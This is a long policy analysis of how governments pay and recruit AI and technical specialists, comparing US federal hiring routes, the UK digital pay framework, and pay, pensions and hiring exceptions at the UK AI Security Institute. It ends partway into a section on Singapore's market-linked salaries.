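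For occasional advice, an agency can hire a part-time expert as a special government employee, an ethics category for people it expects to need for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They can work without pay, or the agency can pay them as experts or consultants. The usual maximum pay is the daily equivalent of the top General Schedule base salary, about $630 in 2026. An expert paid that rate for 130 days would earn about $81,900, but can keep an outside job and its salary.

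That makes the category attractive for someone at an AI company, but it limits what the person can do. Conflict-of-interest rules on finances still cover the outside employer unless an exemption or waiver applies. An Anthropic engineer could probably teach federal staff to write better software tests but could hardly evaluate a new Claude model.

The Defense Department can also exchange staff with companies. The company keeps paying its employee and cannot bill the government for the salary, so a highly paid engineer costs the department very little. The law bars the engineer from seeing nonpublic information of commercial value to the company. An AI testing center could hardly operate under that rule, because its staff need to see competing developers' unreleased models. The Tech Force avoids this arrangement by putting company nominees on the federal payroll.

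| Route | Pay rule | Time limit | Main ethics rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA detail | Home employer's salary, with no federal cap | Two years, plus up to two more | No part in matters that affect the home employer's finances |
| Term appointment | Federal salary, with the usual cap | Usually more than one year and up to four | Full federal conflict-of-interest rules |
| Special government employee | No pay, or usually up to about $630 a day | 130 days in any 365 | Financial conflict rules apply, with lighter limits on outside work |
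| Defense Department company exchange | Company pays | Three months to two years, up to four in total | No access to information of commercial value to the company |

### Fresh knowledge and lost memory

Rotation is more useful in AI than in most fields because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. A researcher who came from a university laboratory last month may know methods that a permanent employee has never used. Borrowed experts also take knowledge of government back to their students and colleagues.

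The evidence for these benefits is thin, even at NSF. Freyman found that the number of states with no rotators fell from 11 to six between 2016 and 2020, and that more rotators came from outside the main research universities. This shows that NSF was reaching more institutions, but not that it was funding better science. In 2018 GAO reported that NSF had not fully evaluated the results, partly because rotators worked so closely with permanent staff that their contributions were hard to separate.

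The loss of experience is easier to estimate. If a borrowed evaluator needs six months to learn the agency's systems, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year assignment but only an eighth of a four-year one. NSF acknowledged that constant turnover made smooth handovers difficult. This would be a particular problem for an AI center if the only person who understood an old test left before the next version of a model arrived, because nobody could be sure that the old and new results were comparable.

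Permanent staff can preserve that knowledge only if there are enough of them. NSF lost 18.3 percent of its workforce between September 2024 and October 2025, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026). In February 2026, its chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, called the staff count of about 1,300 "too low". Employees had complained in a July 2025 letter that unstable jobs and uncertain funding were driving experienced people out.

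It is probably safest to have borrowed experts design new AI tests and train permanent colleagues to run them. Permanent staff should keep the records and make decisions about particular companies. Giving borrowed experts a larger role would bring in more recent expertise, but it would also create more conflicts of interest to manage and more work to hand over.

### Trial periods and the dismissals of 2025

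Agencies can dismiss new employees much more easily during their probationary or trial period, and in early 2025 the Trump administration used this to cut the workforce. In court filings, agencies reported dismissing about 24,000 probationary employees. Many dismissal letters cited performance, even when the employee had received good reviews. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed the dismissals, but he did not order agencies to reinstate the employees.

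The recruits of Biden's AI talent surge were highly vulnerable to dismissal. Judging by the government's counts, at least 78 had probably served less than a year when the dismissals began. Others were still in two-year trial periods. It is unclear how many lost their jobs.

Technical skill gave these recruits no legal protection. In February 2025, NSF dismissed 168 people, including part-time experts, and took back about half of them in early March. When it cut its temporary workforce that May, it chose whom to keep partly by field, and AI was a priority. AI specialists were therefore safer when managers considered people's work than when they looked mainly at employment status.

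The risk of an assignment ending early is much smaller for a professor on loan than for an engineer who resigned from a company. The professor goes back to her university salary, while the engineer may have lost both a job and unvested shares. Suppose the engineer left a $350,000 salary and sees a 10 percent chance of losing the federal job and then spending four months out of work before returning to industry. At the old salary, the expected loss is about $11,700, or 6 percent of a year's pay at the federal cap.

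That is small compared with the $152,800 a year the engineer already gives up by working for the government. The dismissals may therefore hurt recruitment more among people whose outside offers pay only slightly more, such as statisticians and ordinary software engineers, because security was one of the main advantages of a federal job for them.

Thousands of people applied to the Tech Force despite the dismissals, although its two-year jobs never offered much security. An agency could still reassure candidates by deciding early whether to issue the public-interest certification they need to stay after the trial period, and by telling them how to earn it. Unpaid leave with a written right to return would give people from industry some of the protection that professors already have.

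## Pay for digital specialists in the British civil service

British departments can pay technologists more than other staff at the same grade through the Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT) pay framework, which adds an allowance to salaries in technical jobs that are hard to fill. They don't have to borrow people from universities or build a separate pay system like the one at DHS. Civil Service World reported in 2024 that the framework was about four years old and that allowances went up to £10,000 a year. Some now approach £19,000. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026), which sets the rules for pay below the Senior Civil Service, calls the framework the Government Digital, Data and Cyber Pay Framework. AISI is exempt from it.

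### From job offer to allowance

The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* explains how Britain's interior ministry sets the allowance. A data scientist from a private company who passes an interview for a Grade 7 job outside London receives a provisional offer at £62,732, the bottom of the pay range, where outside recruits to these jobs always start. Once she accepts, she has ten working days to assess herself online against the six skills in the job advertisement, with evidence for each. Officials take up to ten more working days to review her answers and set her proficiency level. The allowance can raise her pay to a maximum of £80,400.

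| Grade | Lowest base pay outside London | Lowest base pay in London | Highest total with allowance | Largest allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Executive Officer, just below Grade 7 | £49,850 | £53,850 | £57,400 | £7,550 |
| Grade 7 | £62,732 | £66,732 | £80,400 | £17,668 |
| Grade 6 | £76,879 | £80,879 | £95,600 | £18,721 |

The assessment runs alongside security checks, so it doesn't have to delay her start. But she has to accept the provisional offer before she knows her pay, which could be £62,732 or up to 28 percent more. A candidate with a firm offer from a company may not wait for the result.

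Self-assessment is less risky here than it was in American hiring. The department has already chosen the recruit by interview, so someone who exaggerates may cost it money but cannot displace a better candidate.

Because the maximum total is fixed, a top-rated recruit appears to earn £80,400 both in London and elsewhere, with a higher base salary and a smaller allowance in London. Annual raises in base pay also shrink the allowance unless the Home Office raises its targets. The target range for Senior Executive Officers starts at £46,800, which is already below the lowest base salary.

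### What data scientists and machine-learning engineers earn

The framework takes its roles from a government-wide list of digital jobs and skills. The list includes data scientist and machine-learning engineer, according to the Government Digital Service's *Civil Service job grades in this framework*. Actual pay varies widely between departments. The next table uses four advertisements from 2026: the Ministry of Justice's *Senior Data Scientist (National)* (2026) and *Lead Data Scientist (Python)*; *Senior Data Scientist* (2026) from 10DS, the data science team at the prime minister's office; and *Senior ML / AI Engineer* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

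| Job | Base pay | Largest allowance | Lowest base pay plus full allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior data scientist, Ministry of Justice, outside London | £42,914–£46,182 | £9,424 | £52,338 |
| Senior data scientist, Ministry of Justice, London | £49,325–£53,081 | £7,440 | £56,765 |
| Lead data scientist, Ministry of Justice, outside London | £58,511–£65,329 | £16,014 | £74,525 |
| Lead data scientist, Ministry of Justice, London | £63,343–£70,725 | £15,970 | £79,313 |
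| Senior data scientist, 10DS, London | £73,690 | £33,612 | £107,302 |
| Senior machine-learning engineer, DSIT | £54,415–£64,995 | None mentioned | £54,415 |

In the Ministry of Justice's advertisement for a senior post, the allowance almost certainly comes on top of the advertised salary. The advertisement says the salary "may include" the allowance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the salary range is smaller than the allowance.

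DSIT advertised for a technical lead who had already built and run AI products with real users. Five major departments use one of the team's products. The advertisement listed no allowance, although DSIT's own Government Digital Service oversees the pay framework. A data scientist at 10DS could earn almost twice as much as a new DSIT engineer. The two jobs may differ in seniority, but 10DS said it cared more about aptitude and attitude than existing expertise.

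DSIT expects new entrants to start at the bottom of the pay range. Automatic annual pay steps like those on the General Schedule have largely disappeared in Britain, and the Cabinet Office does not allow departments to propose new ones. An engineer who joins on £54,415 therefore has no guarantee of reaching £64,995. DSIT does, however, contribute £15,764 a year to her pension, or 28.97 percent of her salary.

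### The business case for paying more

A department must make a business case before it can use the framework. It agrees the case with the pay team at the Government Digital Service, whose analysts check the department's data and estimated savings, according to a job advertisement on Manchester Digital. The department usually pays for the allowances by cutting its spending on contractors. The cost of the allowances does not count toward the 3.5 percent limit on the average pay award for 2026–27.

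According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), the average digital contractor in the public sector cost £182,000 in 2023, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee. Replacing a contractor with a permanent employee would save £121,000, enough to pay six people the largest Grade 7 allowance at the Home Office, before payroll taxes. The saving may be smaller if contractors do more senior work than permanent staff.

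This way of funding allowances is much more useful to a department with many contractors than to a regulator that is setting up its first AI team and has no contractors to cut. The Cabinet Office says it might also approve cases with clear evidence of avoided future costs, which would probably be the regulator's best argument.

The Government Digital Service reported that an updated framework won approval in March 2025 for use in all departments. Under the May 2026 pay guidance, the government's chief people officer or an equivalent official can approve a department's request to exceed the pay limit if its jobs match the standard profiles. Other requests normally need approval from the chief secretary to the Treasury, a minister, although officials can approve small ones that affect fewer than 500 staff. The FDA, a civil service union, listed quicker approval for specialist skills among the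 main changes in the guidance.

Under the guidance, the government will not consider other requests for pay based on capability or performance in 2026–27. A department that wanted to pay an AI model evaluator for rare skills would therefore do best to fit the job into one of the framework's existing roles, such as data scientist.

### Salaries above £174,000

HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires separate approval for new central government appointments that pay more than £174,000 a year or carry a possible bonus of more than £25,000. Allowances count toward the £174,000, but bonuses and normal pension contributions do not.

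In 2010, the new coalition government began requiring Treasury approval for public salaries higher than the prime minister's, then £142,500. The threshold later rose to £150,000, and the Treasury raised it to £174,000 in 2025 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). The current guidance does not mention the prime minister. Voters could easily understand a comparison with his pay, but it did not reflect the market for engineers.

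The chief secretary to the Treasury decides, though the civil service's chief operating officer can approve some Senior Civil Service salaries. The department first needs the agreement of its minister and its top official. It then submits evidence on the job's importance, the specialist skills involved and what comparable employers pay. The Treasury asks for at least three weeks to decide.

A department needs approval before it can advertise a salary above the threshold. If the chief secretary agrees to a higher figure for an exceptional candidate, the department still must not advertise that figure, so the people it is meant to attract may never apply. A department that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to five times the pay package, and the National Audit Office, which audits central government, may qualify its accounts.

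These controls affect few engineers, since even the best-paid Grade 6 specialist at the Home Office earns £95,600. They matter more for leaders. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) describes a job coordinating AI adoption across departments, with a maximum salary £11,000 below the threshold. *Government digital profession given licence to offer £45k a year extra* (Trendall, 2022) reports on a 2022 pilot that let some senior or highly skilled digital staff receive up to £45,000 a year extra. Adding that much to the director's salary would require approval.

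The rules are more generous for staff on loan from companies. Only the part of the salary that the department reimburses counts towards the threshold for Treasury approval, so a department could borrow an engineer who earns £250,000 and reimburse the company £100,000 without asking the Treasury. The American loan program excludes companies. The British rule saves money, but a department that borrowed an engineer to test AI models would have to make sure that the engineer's employer had no stake in the results.

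### Half of recruitment campaigns fail

About half of the civil service's digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22 percent in 2019, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Departments were still hiring many people, and digital staff grew from 3 percent of the central government workforce in 2021 to around 6 percent by the time of the review. But the civil service's digital teams had only about two technical staff for every non-technical one, compared with four at high-performing companies.

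The failure rate rose while departments were adopting the pay framework. That is discouraging, but it does not show that allowances are ineffective, because many departments did not pay them and private salaries may have risen faster. The review gives only one success rate for the whole civil service, so it does not show whether departments with the framework did better. The Government Digital Service could probably make that comparison using the recruitment data departments submit with their business cases.

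Low pay is a plausible cause of the failures, at least for some jobs. Technical architects earned 36 percent less than their private-sector counterparts, a difference of £30,000. Cybersecurity staff earned 35 percent less, and software developers only 10 percent less. The review gives no separate figures for data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The Home Office's largest Grade 7 allowance would cover 59 percent of the pay gap for technical architects, if the review's salary figures exclude allowances.

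Average attrition was 6 to 15 percent a year, which the review considered low, and some of those who left went to other public bodies. The review suggested that departments were keeping poor performers while giving the best people too little reason to stay. One senior leader complained of constantly losing talented people to companies with better pay and more flexible working. Average attrition does not show whether the strongest engineers are leaving, because it counts everyone equally.

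### Why departments keep paying contractors

Contractors made up about 18 percent of the public sector's digital workforce in 2023 but around 40 percent of its cost. Departments use them partly because salaries are uncompetitive, but also for two reasons that allowances cannot fix. Departments face limits on staff numbers, and they can sometimes pay outside suppliers from capital budgets, which are easier to obtain than money for permanent staff. A department may therefore be unable to hire an engineer for £61,000 but have the money for a contractor at £182,000.

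The wider funding system has the same bias toward new projects over running costs. According to the review, the National Audit Office found in February 2024 that this bias encouraged short-term solutions and worsened the risks from old computer systems.

AI work already depends heavily on suppliers. The environment department, Defra, had no permanent AI and data science team, so it outsourced AI development and then struggled to put the results to use. The Department for Work and Pensions had its own AI directorate but still relied heavily on suppliers.

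Some public bodies train their own specialists instead. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency has built an internal digital workforce since 2015, and all its junior software engineers come through its training programs. The Government Digital Service had put 24 data scientists through a 12-week course in machine-learning engineering by July 2025, and expected the total to reach 50 by December. Training is a sensible way to fill mid-level jobs, though it will also make graduates of the course more attractive to companies.

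### Moving for a raise

In June 2026 Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service, told a House of Commons committee that "the quickest way to get a pay rise is to move". She called this "obviously the wrong incentive" (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026) and "crazy" (Markson, *Curiosity and ‘crazy’ pay incentives*, 2026).

The problem Romeo described across the civil service is easy to see in technical jobs. Under the terms in the Ministry of Justice's *Head of Technology and Data Engineering*, a civil servant promoted into the post gets a raise of at least 10 percent. An engineer who gets better at the same job can expect an average award of no more than 3.5 percent, unless the department pays a skills allowance.

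The pay framework should reduce this incentive, because specialists can earn more for their skills without a promotion and lose the extra pay if they leave a qualifying job. But departments have adopted it unevenly, and the 2025 review found that this encouraged specialists to move within the public sector for higher pay. An engineer can get a raise by moving from a department without allowances to one that pays them, which doesn't increase the total number of engineers in government.

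Romeo said pay and pensions needed a fundamental review that would take more than a few weeks. She also wanted to bring in world-class AI experts, perhaps by expanding an existing fellowship program, but did not say what they would earn. Keir Starmer's government, which had agreed her objectives, ended later in 2026, so it is unclear how much of this will happen.

The government limited the general raise for senior civil servants to 2.5 percent for 2026–27 and set aside another 1 percent of the senior pay bill for exceptional performers, according to Government Business' *Performance-related pay for senior civil servants*. The extra money rewards people for doing a job well, but it is too little to close a 35 percent pay gap.

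### Unequal pay and lost pension

Allowances also mean that people at the same grade earn different amounts for similar work. The Home Office's *What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?* describes a second, smaller scheme with three paid levels of skill: practitioner, expert and "guru". At Grade 7, a data guru receives an allowance of £9,950 a year and a user research guru £6,000. A guru in a delivery role receives more, £11,300, even though the 2025 review found that the civil service already had too many project managers relative to technical staff.

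Neither Home Office allowance counts toward a pension. If the largest Grade 7 allowance of £17,668 were ordinary salary, the employer would contribute about £5,100 a year more to the employee's pension at the current rate of 28.97 percent. The employee would have to contribute more too, so their net loss is smaller. The Home Office can reduce or withdraw the larger allowance at any time, but it normally gives three months' notice for the smaller one.

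The government argues that allowances direct limited money to the jobs that are hardest to fill. The Home Office says it regularly reviews the smaller allowance to reflect market conditions, priorities and what it can afford. This would be harder if the money were part of contractual salary. The government has responded to differences between departments by opening the framework to all of them.

This is a good reason to pay a cybersecurity specialist more than a user researcher, because their outside offers differ, but it is a weaker justification for paying two equally skilled data scientists different amounts because only one works for a department with an approved business case. Opening the framework to everyone has not solved that problem, since each department still has to fund the higher pay.

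## Pay and hiring at the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's center for testing advanced AI models, pays most of its technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top salary is about £49,000 more than the best-paid Grade 6 specialist earns at the Home Office. AISI keeps these jobs outside the government's Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT) pay framework because they require deep expertise in AI safety. The civil service's hiring regulator also lets it appoint some people without an open competition.

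### A base salary plus an allowance

AISI pays technical staff an ordinary civil service base salary plus a technical talent allowance. The total depends on the scope of the job and the recruit's experience. *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI's careers page, tells candidates that the allowance is part of their regular pay and that they can spend it as they like.

In the table below, the earlier base salaries come from AISI's *Cyber Security researcher* and the current figures from AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement that closed on September 30, 2026.

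| Level | Total salary | Earlier base | Current base | Current allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance makes up 39 to 50 percent of the total. At level 7 it is nearly four times the largest Home Office allowance.

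The new base salaries are 8 to 12 percent higher than the old ones, but total pay did not rise because AISI cut the allowance by the same amount. AISI still advertised the old base for level 4 in April 2026. By August, its advert for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* used the new figures. The £145,000 maximum for ordinary technical jobs has not changed since at least August 2025, so inflation has reduced its real value.

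### A pension on half the salary

The employer contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to an employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. Under the earlier table, someone at level 7 had a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The change in 2026 made a small difference:

- on the earlier base: 0.2897 × £68,770 = about £19,900
- on the current base: 0.2897 × £74,605 = about £21,600
- on the whole salary, if it all counted: 0.2897 × £145,000 = about £42,000

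A level 7 researcher on £145,000 therefore still receives about £20,400 a year less in employer pension contributions than if the full salary were pensionable. The researcher's salary and pension contribution total £166,600, the same as for an ordinary civil servant on £129,200. AISI's Director gets a pension on the full salary, so even a Director on £100,000 would receive a larger contribution (£28,970) than the researcher.

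Over ten years, the missing contributions add up to about £204,000 at current rates. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 doesn't help much, because both levels have the same base salary and the £10,000 difference between the top of level 6 and level 7 is all allowance.

### What the leaders earn

AISI has offered more for its most senior jobs. AISI's *Research Director* (2025) states that senior technical staff generally earned £105,000 to £145,000, but that AISI would consider a higher, unspecified salary for this post.

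In June 2026 AISI advertised two jobs whose holders would lead the institute as equals. *Director AISI* offered £100,000 to £162,500 to run policy, national security work and operations. *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000 to run the science. The Chief Research Officer's minimum salary was 42 percent above the Director's maximum, and it was fully pensionable, with an employer contribution of £66,631.

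The pay gap between the Director and the Chief Research Officer, who lead AISI as equals, makes sense if AISI considered what each could earn elsewhere. A senior official who knows the national security agencies gets far fewer offers at £230,000 than a leading AI researcher does. The Chief Research Officer's salary is also well above the £174,000 threshold for Treasury approval, so the government was evidently willing to pay it. But AISI expected the Chief Research Officer to stay for at least one year and the Director for at least three, and neither expectation is binding.

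The New York Times converted £145,000 to about $195,000 in May 2026. At that rate, £230,000 is about $309,000. Anthropic advertised $350,000 for a senior research engineer, which is only 13 percent more. But someone qualified to lead AISI's research could probably get a much better offer than that.

AISI advertises no salary above £145,000 for an exceptional researcher who doesn't want to run the institute. Concern about fairness to other civil servants, or the difficulty of getting another exception approved, seems a more likely reason than cost. Raising ten people from £145,000 to £170,000 would cost £250,000 a year in salary, or 0.4 percent of AISI's annual funding of £66 million, and the new salaries would stay under the Treasury threshold.

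### Appointing people without a competition

The 2010 law that requires open competition for civil service jobs also allows the Civil Service Commission to make exceptions. Section 12 permits an exception if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if it enables people to take part in a government employment program.

AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly and needed specialized AI skills that it could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let a department make a set number of exceptional appointments before it knows whom it wants to hire, as long as each one meets agreed conditions. A "bulk approval" is similar but covers people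 the department has already named.

If a researcher at an AI company contacts AISI, a class approval allows the institute to make her an offer as soon as she passes its assessments, without waiting for a closing date or ranking her against other applicants. Her job must be of a type the Commission has agreed to, and she must go through both technical and behavioral interviews. AISI then reports the appointment to the Commission.

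Unlike American direct-hire authority, the British approval limits the number of appointments and, in AISI's case, how long they last.

The Commission first allowed the department a small number of appointments, then raised that allowance after AISI improved its assessments and reporting. It called this "earned autonomy". This is a sensible way to relax a rule, because the Commission could have refused further appointments if the first few had shown favouritism.

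### Who the exceptions brought in

Every six months the Civil Service Commission publishes the name, job title and length of appointment of people hired through these approvals at or above pay band 2, the director level of the Senior Civil Service. It also lists people hired this way whose salaries are high enough, which is why software engineers appear. *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, the list for April to September 2025, has 33 entries, 15 of them for AISI.

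All 15 were temporary appointments of 24 months. They included research engineers, the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer and a technical program manager, so AISI also used the exception for people who support the research. Fifteen is a minimum, because the list leaves out lower-paid recruits and anyone whose name is confidential, but it is still more than half the number of staff CAISSI had in March 2026.

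Outsiders, including rejected applicants, can use the published list to check whom AISI has hired without a competition. The US government has not published a comparable list of its AI direct hires.

The Commission wrote in January 2026 that it had extended the approach to other organizations. The 2025 list shows 18 appointments outside AISI, and they look quite different:

- 12 lawyers on loan to the Competition and Markets Authority, for five to eight months
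- four academics on loan to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office
- one school improvement adviser on loan to the Department for Education
- one person on a digital secondment at AISI's own parent department

All of these people were on loan from another employer. AISI was the only organization on the list that used the approvals to hire directly. The list combines class and bulk approvals, so it is unclear how many of the 18 came in under AISI's model. Other departments may have adopted the model since then, but there is little evidence yet that it has helped any other AI team.

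### A week from application to first day

As part of the case for exceptions, the Commission wrote that leading AI specialists expect to start work one week after applying.

One week describes the candidates' expectations, and the Commission did not report how long AISI takes. It is hard to see how the institute could be that fast. Its August 2026 advertisement for a biological models researcher lists six stages:

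1. a CV and short application questions
2. a screening interview
3. a technical test to complete at home
4. a technical interview to discuss the test
5. a behavioral interview
6. a final interview with senior leaders

AISI reviews applications for that job as they arrive, so it doesn't have to wait for a deadline. But most people have to give their current employer notice, and every recruit needs criminal record and basic security checks. A week seems very short even for a company, except perhaps when it already knows whom it wants to hire. AISI could settle the question by publishing its average time from application to offer.

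Security vetting can take longer than the interviews, and some candidates cannot pass it. The biological models job requires Developed Vetting, the highest level of clearance in common use. Applicants for it typically need about ten years' residence in Britain, which rules out most people who have built their careers in San Francisco.

Many other AISI jobs need less vetting or none. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, whereas CAISI employs only US citizens. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the leader of AISI's red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American who turned down the usual San Francisco tech job after Harvard. This openness probably helps AISI more than slightly higher pay would. Non-technical applicants must meet the ordinary civil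 service nationality rules.

### More than 100 technical staff

By June 2026 AISI had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The technical team may have grown little since August 2025, when AISI described it as 100 people, but the figures are too round to tell. AISI told the Commission of seven senior appointments in September and October 2025, so the team must have either grown or lost other people.

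The institute has attracted people who could work at leading AI companies. Its leaders in mid-2026 included Jade Leung, who had run a governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AISI's *About*. Recruits to the red team would work with former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to the team's job advertisement.

The New York Times reported that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some called a "tour of duty". It did not report how many, but such packages are rare, so the typical AISI engineer has probably given up much less.

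Recruits who own shares in AI companies may also have to give up more than salary, and no civil service allowance could make up for the largest losses. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, the newspaper reported in May. If he sold at the earlier valuation, every $10,000 of shares would be worth up to $2.25 million at the later one, before allowing for new shares issued since. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right.

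### The people who left

AISI's published staffing figures show how many people work there, not how many leave. The known departures are mostly of leaders:

- Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).
- Oliver Ilott handed over the directorship to Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Ilott stayed in government and now leads its AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).
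- Irving left in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit research organization. He planned to keep advising AISI.
- Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026.
- Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

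Nobody on this list publicly blamed pay, and most still work for the government or advise it. But people rarely announce that they are leaving for money, and leaders' careers are weak evidence about engineers at levels 3 to 7, who are subject to the £145,000 ceiling.

Turnover among AISI's leaders is itself a risk. Of the five leaders that AISI's website named in June 2026, three had left those posts by November. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a longtime government AI adviser who had helped set up the institute, would be its director and Nate Burnikell its chief strategy officer. By late November, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) described both men as AISI's directors. It is unclear whether anyone has taken the £230,000 research job. AISI needs a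 strong candidate for it more than it did in June, because Irving and Leung have left their full-time posts.

### A pay specialist on £44,620

In mid-2026 the institute was also recruiting someone to work on pay and retention. *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* described the job as helping to solve "complex and novel problems" in these areas and called the work a top priority for the Director and the chief technology officer. The recruit would work on the technical allowance, develop unusual forms of reward, prepare proposals for senior salaries, and maintain up-to-date evidence on what other employers pay.

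AISI probably wouldn't have made this a top priority if it were comfortable with its retention, but the advertisement doesn't show that many people were leaving. AISI may have been trying to prevent a problem as Anthropic and OpenAI became more valuable, or preparing for the end of its two-year appointments.

Those appointments are a good reason to act soon. AISI reported three of its exceptional appointments to the Commission in April 2025, so they probably end in the spring of 2027. At least a dozen more will end later that year. Some of these people may want to stay, but they would normally have to win an open competition to get a permanent job, and valued engineers may well look at other offers before reapplying for their own jobs.

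The new specialist would earn £44,620, less than a third of the level 7 salary. AISI offered no technical allowance because this was an ordinary civil service job. Someone who has designed pay for a technology company could earn far more elsewhere, so the institute will probably hire a capable official who will have to learn the AI labor market on the job.

In July 2026, the new government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet. The Commission had agreed the hiring exceptions with the old department, so the Cabinet Office presumably has to meet the same conditions and reporting requirements. AISI was still advertising the full salary range after the move.

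### How much the salary explains

AISI's maximum salary of £145,000 converts to about $195,000, slightly less than the $197,200 that CAISSI can pay. Yet AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while CAISSI had only 20 to 30 employees in total, so the salary ceiling cannot account for the difference in size.

However, the same salary may be more attractive in London than in San Francisco, where many more employers pay above the US federal cap. Figures in the British government's 2025 digital review imply that private employers paid technical architects about £83,000, less than the bottom of AISI's level 4. An experienced British software engineer with no offer from a leading AI company could therefore get a raise by joining AISI.

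Without the allowance, a level 7 researcher would earn £74,605, or about $100,000, and moving from Anthropic's $350,000 job would mean a 71 percent pay cut. With the allowance, the researcher earns £145,000 and the cut is 44 percent. Many people can cover rent and support a family in London on that salary but could not on half of it. The allowance probably doesn't persuade anyone to join for the money, but it allows more people to join for other reasons.

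AISI's budget is the clearest of its other advantages. At £66 million a year, it is eight or nine times CAISSI's. If all 100 technical staff earned £145,000, their salaries and pension contributions would take up a quarter of the budget, so AISI can afford to create new jobs as well as fill existing ones.

Access to unreleased models is harder to value but may matter more to a researcher. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. Few employers other than the AI companies can offer work like this. But AISI's researchers are not told how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times, so someone who wants to study training is still better off at a company.

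AISI also offers its staff priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. They share it with other researchers, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing power one AISI team can get. But a researcher who would otherwise go to a university would probably see this access as a big improvement.

Irving gives the best account of how an individual weighed these things. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. He had expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind, because he thought companies' access to models and computing power made them the best place for it. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he called that view "a bad take" and wrote that independent researchers could do far more than he had assumed. He praised his colleagues and the access to senior decision-makers, and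 called AISI his favorite job so far. He did not discuss his salary.

Irving is one senior researcher, and he was using both essays to recruit others. People who turned AISI down because of pay have not written essays about it. His account is still useful because he changed his mind about a specific point, which suggests that some candidates underestimate the research they could do in government.

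Political support is the hardest of AISI's advantages to separate from the rest, because its budget, model access and hiring exceptions all depend on it to some degree. Rishi Sunak created the institute as prime minister in 2023, and it has kept its role under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Irving wrote that government friction declined as the institute produced results and officials gave it more freedom, which matches the Commission's description of how AISI earned its extra appointments. Copying AISI's salary table would probably help a new testing center less if the center lacked similar political support.

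AISI could learn more about the effect of pay from its own records. Its policy and operations staff share the researchers' mission and political backing and work with many of the same colleagues, but they do not get the technical allowance and few have offers from AI companies. If level 7 researchers leave much faster than policy staff of similar seniority, the £145,000 ceiling is a likely cause.

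## Market-linked pay in Singapore

Singapore uses private pay as the starting point for most public salaries, whereas Britain pays AISI's researchers a talent allowance as an exception to its ordinary salary scales. Singapore's government uses a published formula for ministers' pay and compares civil servants' pay with private pay every few years. Engineers at the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the state, have separate salaries. GovTech matters most for AI hiring, although most of the public argument is about ministers' pay.

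### Ministers and the top 1,000 earners

The government first linked ministers' salaries to private incomes in 1994, using the top earners in six professions. The resulting salaries were unpopular, and the government cut them by about 36 percent after the 2011 election, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet.

The present formula dates from that reform. The Public Service Division's *White Paper Salaries for a Capable and Committed Government* sets out its principles. Pay should be high enough that capable people are "not deterred" from serving, ministers should accept a discount as a sacrifice, and they should receive no hidden perks. The formula gives a reference salary for a minister at the entry grade, MR4:

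reference salary = 0.6 × median income of the 1,000 highest-earning citizens

In 2026 an independent committee recalculated it. The table below combines the committee's result with the 2012 figures in The Straits Times' *Ministerial salaries* (2018), assuming that the package is still worth 20 months' pay, 13 of them fixed.

| | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
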